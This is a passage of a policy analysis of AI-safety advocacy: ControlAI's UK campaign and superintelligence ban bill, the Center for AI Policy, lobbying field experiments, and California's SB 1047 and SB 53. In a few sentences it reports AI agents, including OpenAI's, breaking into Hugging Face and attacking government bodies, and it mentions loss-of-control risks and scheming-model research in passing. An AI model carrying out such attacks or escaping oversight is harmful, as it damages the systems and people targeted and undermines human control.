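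The authors also rate ControlAI's request as a demanding one, which is debatable. The statement did not mention a ban, and it asked for regulation that the government had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who became one of the campaign's leading voices, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean serious investment in British AI along with formal recognition of the threat and guardrails, though ControlAI would presumably have ranked investment lower.

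ControlAI was therefore fast for a newcomer, but its results per member of staff were not exceptional. lgonza and the co-author conclude that funding its outreach is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. That conclusion holds only if signatures lead to laws and those laws reduce the danger, and they test neither assumption in their comparison. The Big Ask had the worst rate of the four but the best result, because Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Zero Hour gathered twice as many signatures as ControlAI, yet in January 2025 the Commons adjourned the debate on its bill without passing it.

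### Industry's 530 meetings

lgonza and the co-author also counted the opposition. From the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department then responsible for technology, industry had almost nine meetings for each one that anyone else had. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 there, more than all non-industry groups together.

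These 530 meetings and ControlAI's 160 briefings differ too much to show which side worked harder. More than 50 organisations held the 530 meetings, and many of the meetings may have been about investment or public services rather than resisting regulation, whereas ControlAI used its briefings to make one request. Industry mostly met ministers, while ControlAI mostly met backbenchers and peers. Ministers must publish their meetings but ordinary members need not, so it is unknown how often companies met the same backbenchers.

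Judging by the figures, ControlAI seems to have been working where access was easiest. In Britain the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and usually has a majority, so few bills pass without its consent. Forty-six MPs can embarrass ministers but are too few to outvote them. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office, but industry was in regular contact with the people who would decide.

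### From signatures to a bill

MPs who supported ControlAI called for a ban on superintelligence in debates and articles in December 2025. The Lords held two debates on the subject the next month, one of them about an international moratorium.

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored, would have allowed a minister to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency likely to cause severe harm to life, national security or vital infrastructure. The minister would also have had to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. According to Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, the amendment described superintelligent AI as systems that can compromise national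 security on their own, "escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This defines superintelligence by the damage it could do, rather than by the usual comparison with human ability.

Parliament did not pass the bill that spring, and the King's Speech in May confirmed that it would continue in the next session, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) notes. The Commons debated new clauses on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The shutdown power evidently did not survive, because in September peers were still asking the government for emergency powers to switch off dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

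By then two events in July had changed the politics. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Britain had got a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who gave the minister for AI a place at cabinet meetings.

Sobel tried again on 8 September with a separate Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill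 to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the American ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled two weeks after Sobel's bill.

The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than the campaign statement, because signing it meant calling for a ban. More than 70 signed the letter, fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, but still a large share. This suggests that many supporters were willing to go further than the statement did.

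Sobel's route gave the bill little chance. The Ten Minute Rule lets a backbencher introduce a bill after a short speech in its favour, but it does not guarantee a proper debate. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the debate on a bill's main principles, for Friday 13 November. On Fridays, such bills wait behind those of MPs who have won debating time in a ballot. If time runs out, a single MP can block a bill by calling "object". The rule therefore gives a campaign publicity, but the government can easily block the bill.

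Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a more unusual reason for refusing. Narayan said at the Labour conference that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train large language models. Narayan saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a technology lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who uses their work without permission, but developers may legally train on material they own or have licensed. A shortage of data centres is not a ban either, and companies can build more. Still, by claiming that a ban already existed, Narayan accepted the campaign's goal rather than arguing against it.

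### The government's own clause

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the cyber bill could protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". In the statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan also promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and research into how to check what AI developers are doing. The statement did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

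A week later the government proposed its own amendment on AI. Its stated purpose was to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation, after consulting industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as far broader. On this reading, if an energy company or data centre relied on an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith objects that the government introduced such wide powers at the last main stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to examine them. Britain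 also depends on foreign models, and Smith fears that more regulation will make developers slower to release them there.

The bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

The clause is much weaker than a ban on superintelligence, and the powers Smith describes do not include Sobel's emergency shutdown. But the 125 lawmakers who signed the statement asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, and a power to inspect and test would be a step towards that, though how large a step depends on the rules ministers write.

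### How much was ControlAI's doing?

ControlAI almost certainly changed what its supporters did. Without it, there would probably have been no signed statement, and Sobel's March amendment, which ControlAI helped write, would have looked different or not existed. Few other groups were asking MPs for anything similar.

Its influence on the government's clause is much less certain. Sobel had tried to add AI powers to the same bill seven months earlier, so officials already had an example. But the bill was also the obvious place to respond to an AI agent that had just carried out a cyberattack. By October journalists were reporting that AI agents had attacked or tried to attack government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had also resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

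The government's concern about loss of control predates most of the campaign. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a security conference in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". ControlAI had few supporters at the time. García Martínez recommends quoting the speech to other politicians. In the Commons on 7 September, Narayan also raised the danger of AI agents acting on their own. This was the day before Sobel introduced the ban and four days before the letter to Burnham.

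The new prime minister is another explanation. Burnham promised at the Labour conference to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to develop a global code on its benefits and risks. Such a code, which aims partly to capture AI's benefits, falls far short of a treaty against superintelligence. The promise came within weeks of the letter asking for G20 action, so the letter may have helped. But Burnham was a new leader who had just promoted the AI minister, and AI dominated the news that year, so he had other reasons to choose the subject.

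The July break-in probably prompted government action on AI, as the comet had on asteroids. But NASA adopted the astronomers' target, while the British government rejected ControlAI's central demand and wrote something else. ControlAI most plausibly helped by having already briefed members and drafted a law when the news broke. Judging whether it did more would require papers showing whether officials were planning AI powers before March.

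Some people who share ControlAI's fear of extinction are unimpressed by its results. They argue that signing a statement takes a minute and commits a member to little, and that members may sign many such statements and forget them. The Lords discuss several subjects on every sitting day and have limited power, so these critics consider two debates there weak evidence of success. They would be more impressed if many of the signatories made AI one of their main concerns. They also doubt that ControlAI has shown that its approach works better than more modest work, such as winning money for the government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models.

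Their objection is right about policy, but the signatures do show that politicians will put their names to a warning about extinction. More than a hundred did, though experienced people had said they would not. That matters to other groups, some of which had avoided the subject for fear of losing their audience. It is harder to say whether many members made AI a main concern. Sobel plainly did, and the 11 co-sponsors and the signatories of the September letter did more than sign once, but most of the 125 may have done nothing else.

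### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP concentrated on Congress because federal law could bind the world's leading AI companies. Its most ambitious proposal was a licensing system for powerful AI, with independent auditors, security built into computer hardware and emergency powers for the government. It knew Congress was unlikely to pass this soon, so it also drafted smaller bills to protect whistleblowers, improve cybersecurity and require developers to plan for dangerous capabilities.

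In two years, the Center for AI Policy's staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional aides. They also ran eight briefings, which reached over 150 aides, and a demonstration day where researchers showed politicians what AI could do. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, found that some offices did not know basic facts. In December 2024, at least five were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover employees of AI developers. The following April, one official asked for material explaining what a data centre was. Green-Lowe guessed that an average congressional aide had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

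CAIP had no equivalent of ControlAI's statement, and its achievements were harder to count. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills. Among other changes, the edits gave a safety office more powers and safety officials a secure budget. CAIP publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their announcements. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress who had promised to prioritize AI safety. One of them, Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their security commitments, in language that echoed CAIP's questionnaire for candidates.

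Accepted edits and adopted wording are small results, but in some ways they are better evidence of influence than a signature. An accepted edit changes the text of a bill, and an office that adopts a group's wording probably got it from the group. But Congress passes only a small fraction of the bills its members introduce, and an edit to a bill that fails does not change the law. When asked whether the work had made a difference, one former staff member said "we don't really know".

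Two years was also a short time to win a law. Policy had not changed after two years on most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. CAIP also faced much larger teams. Green-Lowe, quoted by García Martínez, counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. CAIP's failure to win a law in that time is therefore weak evidence that its approach could not have worked.

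### Why funders stopped paying

The former staff member who wrote an account of CAIP's closure had expected to blame funders who disliked advocacy, but came to a different view after several people who knew the funders said CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more. It had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs, and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. None of the people consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

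Funders also worried about advocacy in general, because when it fails it can make an issue partisan or entrench a bad rule, while failed research mostly wastes money. Some feared that a weak group would take up time that politicians might have given to a better one. CAIP's staff took the risks of failed advocacy seriously and built relationships with both parties, though they pointed out that AI was becoming a political issue with or without them. They thought the worry about politicians' time was mostly mistaken, because an official who learns about a subject may want to hear more. Congressman Bill Foster, for example, attended CAIP's demonstration day and later went to other events on AI safety.

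The staff concluded that funders set too high a standard for advocacy. They estimated that advocacy received less than 3 percent of AI safety spending and that American AI policy had three, or perhaps five, researchers for every advocate. More than ten fellowships trained researchers, but none prepared people to go directly into advocacy. The main funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, which may have made research proposals easier to judge. American tax law is another obstacle, since donations to groups that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible and many foundations cannot make them.

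These estimates come from people whose employer had just lost its funding, and a ratio alone does not show that the balance is wrong. García Martínez agrees that advocacy needs more money but puts less weight on the ratio. Green-Lowe argued that a paper with "extinction risk" in its title does not reduce the risk just by being published. The mirror-bacteria campaign, which also relied on private persuasion, supports this argument. Yet ControlAI's briefings also depend on research, including the experiment on scheming models and the opinion poll, and a 45-minute meeting would be much harder for an advocate with no such material to present.

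The case for more advocates is strongest where research already supports a specific rule that lawmakers have not heard of, as with the gap in whistleblower protection, and weaker where nobody has worked out what the law should say. ControlAI has since taken up part of CAIP's work in Washington. It briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as aides in more than 90 offices, in roughly nine months with the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff.

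CAIP's staff also complained that funders prefer results they can see quickly. ControlAI's list of names suits that preference because donors can watch it grow from month to month. A group that quietly improves a bill has much less to show, even if the improvement matters more. Funders who reward visible results may therefore get more signatures and fewer good amendments.

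## Do briefings and constituent letters move legislators? Field experiments

About half of the lawmakers who met ControlAI signed its statement, but nobody knows how many would have signed if they had only received the text by email. Finding out would mean comparing them with similar lawmakers who had no briefing. Those are hard to find because campaigners choose whom to approach and lawmakers decide whether to meet them.

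These choices can make a campaign look more or less persuasive than it was. A campaign that meets mostly sympathetic members will look persuasive even if it changes nobody's mind. One that concentrates on doubters may win several over and still have less support among the members it met than among the rest. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, describe the same problem with political donations, which may go to a group's existing allies or to legislators whose support is in doubt. Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, found that the lobbying a member of Congress receives also depends partly on how conservative the district is.

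In a field experiment, researchers work with a real campaign and randomly choose which legislators it contacts. The two groups then differ only by chance and by the contact, so the campaign probably caused any large enough difference in what they do afterwards. Researchers usually count everyone they assigned to a briefing, including those who refused it, because members who accept tend to be friendlier to the campaign. ControlAI's sign-up rate leaves out members who never agreed to meet, so it would be lower if calculated this way.

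A campaign can randomize its briefings without giving up much. ControlAI could not brief all of Parliament in the same month, so it could have briefed members in random order and compared those already briefed with those still waiting.

### Lobbyists and legislative staff

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two unnamed American state legislatures. In each, a lobbyist gave factual information about pending proposals to legislators the researchers had chosen at random.

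The first experiment tested lobbying on 16 bills to help veterans in a Southern state. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who campaigned on veterans' issues. He was assigned 24 legislators and met 22 of them face to face, briefing each on four of the bills. The researchers then checked which bills the legislators cosponsored, or publicly added their names to in support.

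The other three experiments took place in a Northern state and concerned funding for students and colleges. Legislators there cannot cosponsor individual budget items, so the researchers counted tweets of support.

| Date | Lobbyist | Contact | Measure | Support without the information | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Veterans' advocate | Meeting | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% |
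| May 2016 | Lobbyist for a private college | Emails | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| January 2017 | The same lobbyist | Email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| March 2018 | President of a colleges' association | Email | Tweet | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists made legislators more supportive, and the small drops in support could easily be due to chance. The first experiment is the most informative. In the second and third, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent the research only to some, so the comparison measures the effect of the research, not of hearing from a lobbyist. In the fourth, the lobbyist did not contact the comparison group, but no legislator in either group tweeted.

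In another group in the veterans' experiment, a staff member who worked for the legislature's bipartisan Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to other legislators. These legislators cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills covered, ten percentage points more than those who had no briefing. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators heed policy information but are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist.

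That contrast is weaker than it looks because, by chance, the staff member had covered a large share of two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated rise to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Better evidence for staff briefings comes from the same legislature a year earlier. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes working as the Veterans Caucus's intern and briefing 76 legislators, each on four of 16 veterans bills. The other 12 bills served as the comparison, so each legislator's general enthusiasm for veterans could not distort the result. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others. The difference is too large to attribute to chance.

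In briefings on one bill, Zelizer told legislators that it contained a serious drafting error. Those who heard this were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. The result rests on one bill and about 19 briefings, but it suggests that legislators were absorbing the details and not just doing the caucus a favour.

ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy are more like the veterans' advocate than a caucus intern, because legislators know that both groups come with a goal. None of the four experiments tested whether citing other people's authority, as ControlAI does with its list of scientists, can make up for that disadvantage.

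### Cues from colleagues

Legislators also learn from each other. Most members of this legislature shared an office suite with a colleague, so Zelizer could test whether briefing one legislator also influenced the other. Cosponsorship rose by 4.5 points when only the legislator was briefed, by 3.5 points when only the officemate was, and by 11.8 points when both were. The analysis pools the intern's briefings with the staff briefings from the veterans' experiment of March 2016, so it does not independently confirm the results of either.

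The officemate's briefing had an effect only on bills that reached the floor, when the legislator would soon have to vote. Zelizer takes this as a sign that members ask colleagues for guidance when they need it and otherwise ignore the subject.

This supports ControlAI's practice of asking each supporter for an introduction to a colleague. But members of this legislature chose their own officemates, who were often friends from neighbouring districts, and a name on a public list probably influences a member less than a friend's advice. In another of Zelizer's experiments, a caucus of first-term members discussed bills picked at random, and cosponsorship of those bills rose most among members outside the sponsor's party. A campaign that wants support from both parties might therefore benefit from getting members to talk to each other as well as to its staff.

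### Calls and polls from the district

Constituents have had more measurable success than lobbyists. In 2011 a health group in Michigan was campaigning for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called voters, read them a short description of the bill and connected those who were willing to their legislator's office. Bergan and Rick Cole randomly assigned some legislators to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls and others to receive none. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that legislators assigned any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote.

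Legislators who received 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who received 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls is enough. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the groups were also too small to reveal a modest difference. The essay describes an earlier New Hampshire experiment by Bergan in which about three emails per legislator raised support by 20 points, though a footnote puts the increase at 12.

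The Michigan callers had just heard a sympathetic account of the bill, so their calls were evidence of organisation more than of district opinion. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether learning the district's actual opinion changes how legislators vote. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session, and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted.

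A poll of this kind helps a campaign only where the district agrees with the campaign. ControlAI brings a national poll to its briefings, and a member may reasonably wonder whether local voters hold the same views. If local support is weaker, a local poll could lose the campaign that member's vote.

The New Mexico experiment also shows how little data such studies have. The political scientist Alexander Coppock reanalysed it in 2014 and concluded that its true effect was nearly twice the original estimate, because legislators had shared the poll results with each other. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2016) then reported a coding error behind that conclusion. The corrected analysis showed that the experiment was too small to detect whether legislators had shared the results.

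### When 12 points decides a vote

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100, and 45 members already support it. A campaign that reached every member and raised support by 12 points would bring the total to 57, enough to pass. For that increase, it would have to win over 12 of the other 55 members, or more than one in five.

If 20 members supported the bill at the start, the same effect would produce 32 votes and the bill would fail. If 60 members supported it, the bill would pass without the campaign, although the campaign would raise the total to 72 votes, which might be enough to override a governor's veto.

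The bill that starts with 45 votes passes with 51 if the effect is six points, but fails with 49 if it is four. Party leaders also get involved in close votes, and opponents make their own calls to legislators, so the effect may be smallest where it would matter most.

About 7 percent of British MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026. Another 12 percentage points would bring that to 19 percent. That many MPs could sustain a debate but not pass a law against the government's wishes.

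### Donors and access

Advocates can brief a legislator's office only if it agrees to a meeting. In 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 U.S. House offices, all of one party, to seek support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked each office to meet with about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. A randomly chosen third of the emails described these members as "local campaign donors", and the rest described them as "local constituents".

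Kalla and Broockman found that the donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff after 8 of 64 requests (12.5 percent), compared with 3 of 127 (2.4 percent) for the constituents. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few of these meetings. About half of the offices in each group offered a meeting with somebody, so the word "donors" mainly affected how senior that person was.

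The experiment provides almost no evidence on whether those meetings changed anyone's position. Only nine of the 191 members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group, and several of the nine had never answered the request.

Camp and colleagues summarise an experiment in which lobbyists sought legislators' public support for a budget item. Taking the legislators' staff to dinner raised that support by 12 points, while meeting staff in the capitol building did not raise it.

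### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation is who delivers the message. Legislators learn something about votes from a constituent's call, whereas a lobbyist's research informs them about policy but comes from someone with an interest in the answer. Alan Yan compared the two messengers directly in an experiment. He found that a telephone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to back the group's bill, and found some evidence that calls from constituents did.

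It is less clear whether messengers from inside and outside the legislature differ in their effect. In the veterans' experiment, the estimated effects of the staff member and the advocate differed by about five points after the correction for popular bills. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is nearly four points, so it could be due to chance.

It also matters whether legislators have already made up their minds. Zelizer found that briefings worked best on members who were already inclined to support a bill and did little for the rest. Michigan's bullying bill addressed a fairly new subject on which the parties had no clear positions, and Bergan expects calls to matter less on well-known or partisan issues. The advocate on the veterans bills had no detectable effect even though nobody else was lobbying on them, so low salience, meaning that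 few people are paying attention, is not enough by itself.

Some of the null results are compatible with a small benefit. The estimate for the advocate was a fall of 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three. That rules out an effect as large as Michigan's but not a modest one. Larger experiments would help, but the number of legislators limits their size. If an experiment compared 100 legislators who had a briefing with 100 who did not, on a bill that a tenth of them would support anyway, it would probably detect a true rise of 12 points but would usually miss one of four points.

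The experiments also measured different acts. Legislators have to choose at a roll call, but they can ignore a request to tweet, as almost everyone does. Cosponsoring falls somewhere in between. Zelizer quotes the former senator Richard Lugar, who thought it a more considered statement of a politician's views than a vote. Signing ControlAI's statement is closest to cosponsoring, because members volunteer for it and party leaders rarely object. A briefing could persuade a member to sign without changing how they vote. Zelizer's warnings about the flawed bill reduced cosponsorship and votes by similar amounts, but they concerned only one bill, and none of these experiments measured signatures on a statement like ControlAI's.

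Legislators constantly hear from lobbyists, party leaders, reporters and constituents. Camp and colleagues argue that these people cannot all have large, independent effects on the same vote, so most appeals must fail. Striking results are also easier to publish than null ones. The 12-point effect in Michigan is therefore better treated as what a campaign can achieve in good conditions than as a typical result.

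Campaigners sometimes read the evidence less cautiously. In *Experiments in Advocacy*, a guide from an education lobby group, Magee (2020) writes that grassroots lobbying works and that "small numbers of people can make a big difference". That was true of one bullying bill in Michigan, but Magee makes the claim about grassroots lobbying in general.

### Experiments on AI policy

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a post on a London School of Economics blog, reports the largest experiment on AI policy. In late 2021, two researchers from Purdue University and an AI think tank sent about 7,300 state legislators an email that included an invitation to a webinar. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions, which contained a story, expert information or a description of the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either ethics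 or technological competition. Stories drew as many clicks and webinar registrations as expert information.

This suggests that a campaign on a technical subject need not use technical material. But clicking on a link is only a very early step, and the researchers did not ask anyone to support a bill. They also sent the emails a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had a view on AI.

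The politics of AI have since moved further from the conditions in Michigan. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Schiff, 2025) notes that early American policymaking on AI appeared bipartisan and asks whether that will last. Liberals and conservatives already differ in how much they fear that AI will end humanity. If the parties take opposite sides, a few calls from constituents will probably influence legislators less.

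AI could also make letters from constituents less persuasive. In 2020, researchers sent about 7,200 state legislators advocacy letters, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the response rates differed by only 2 percent. The researchers measured replies, not votes, but the result means offices could not reliably tell real concern from fake. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, and an office that knows this has good reason to discount its email. The New Hampshire result, which came from about three emails per legislator, may already be out of date.

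*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) reports that legislators had inaccurate and biased beliefs about what proposals would cost. Seeing expert research improved those beliefs, though legislators learned no better than the public did. By the time they voted, their decisions seemed to rest on accurate beliefs, apparently because the legislature's own procedures had supplied the facts. A campaign's briefing may therefore add little on a subject that official analysts already cover, but it could add more on advanced AI, where the Center for AI Policy found that some congressional offices lacked basic facts.

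### From state bills to extinction risk

None of these experiments involved a risk of extinction, and most involved minor state bills. Legislators can easily explain a vote for an anti-bullying bill to any voter, but backing a ban on superintelligence would require them to defend a strange claim and oppose a rich industry.

*Writing Your Representatives* nevertheless uses the Michigan and New Hampshire results to estimate what letters could do for AI safety. It estimates that passing a bill like California's AI safety law would take about $3.1 million worth of volunteers' time in California and about $58 million worth at the federal level. It also estimates that about 19,000 messages would have a 1 percent chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress.

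These figures are guesses, as the essay acknowledges, and the assumption that every message has the same effect looks doubtful, since in Michigan 65 calls did no more than 22. Congressional offices also receive far more messages than state legislators' offices do. A typical congressional office was already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 a week in 2013, so 22 calls might go unnoticed.

British campaigners have even less evidence to rely on. Party discipline at Westminster is stricter than in most American legislatures, which leaves MPs less freedom to vote as their callers ask. Researchers ran an experiment with People's Vote UK, a group that opposed Brexit, but according to LSE it tested whether mass emails could get supporters to lobby their legislators. Getting supporters to write is not enough, since emails from ControlAI's subscribers won over very few members.

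Lobbying may also have most of its effect before the stage these experiments test. Camp and colleagues studied bills whose wording was largely settled, and they accept that lobbyists may have more influence over what goes into a bill or whether anyone proposes it. The Center for AI Policy's edits and ControlAI's help with Alex Sobel's amendment both came at that earlier stage. Butler and Miller (2022) say in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few studies of any kind connect lobbying to the final fate of bills. Their own study used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin of the positions that interest groups took on each bill. But the groups chose those positions themselves, which brings back the selection problem that random assignment was meant to solve.

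Long relationships are even harder to study. The case against mirror bacteria spread through nearly three years of private conversation, and lobbyists commonly say that they offer trust built over years. To test that, a campaign would have to ignore a randomly chosen half of a legislature for years. Even in the short experiments, the college lobbyist would not risk leaving out certain party leaders, so the researchers excluded them from the random assignment. Leaders decide which bills come to a vote, and it is still unknown whether anyone can sway them.

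## After a veto: AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have set strict safety rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since adopted laws based on its text.

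### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. California allows outside groups to officially sponsor bills, and this one had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction that ControlAI shows to parliamentarians.

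The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down promptly. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, not to copies that other people had downloaded.

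The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked each developer every year. If a violation caused injury or damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty based on the cost of training the model.

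OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote letters opposing the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle such risks, not the states. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also objected. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers. The state Chamber of Commerce was among the groups that urged Newsom to veto it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*.

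By then Wiener had already made concessions. In August he dropped a planned regulatory division and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting.

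In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

The objection about size seems unlikely to have been decisive, because Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He probably cared more about what the vetoed bill required of companies. In his veto message, he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber (2024), the state's Chamber of Commerce, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

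### From an expert report to SB 53

California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote but has not done so for more than forty years. The sponsors therefore needed either a new governor or a bill that Newsom would sign. On the day of the veto, they promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on AI safety legislation.

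When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also announced a group of experts to advise on rules for advanced AI. Its leaders were the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Li, who was one of the bill's best-known critics.

Wiener pursued SB 53 while the experts were still working. The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, and the group published its final report in June. The report called for companies to disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Amendments in the Assembly then required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 to 7, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

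The experts had not endorsed any particular bill, but SB 53's supporters matched its main provisions to the report one by one. To veto SB 53, Newsom would have had to reject ideas from the people he had appointed. The campaign had made a veto politically harder, but it did so by accepting an agenda that the governor's experts had set.

Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, together with the Secure AI Project. The Senate's analysts listed 48 supporters, including labour unions, the University of California, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Center for AI Policy. The eight listed opponents were all business associations, and no AI developer was listed in its own name. Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

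Some provisions became weaker before the bill was enacted. In their letter of support, the sponsors and their allies described a version that let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, and legislators may ignore its recommendations.

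### The four texts compared

The table sets SB 1047 beside the three laws that followed. The New York column gives the final amended text.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois (as the Senate passed it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
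| Safety framework | Write and follow a protocol, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow one's own framework | As SB 53, but "in detail" | As SB 53, from 2028 |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden | Publish a risk assessment | Publish a risk assessment | Publish a risk assessment |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
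| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Liability | Attorney general may seek damages, penalties and court orders | Attorney general may seek penalties | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
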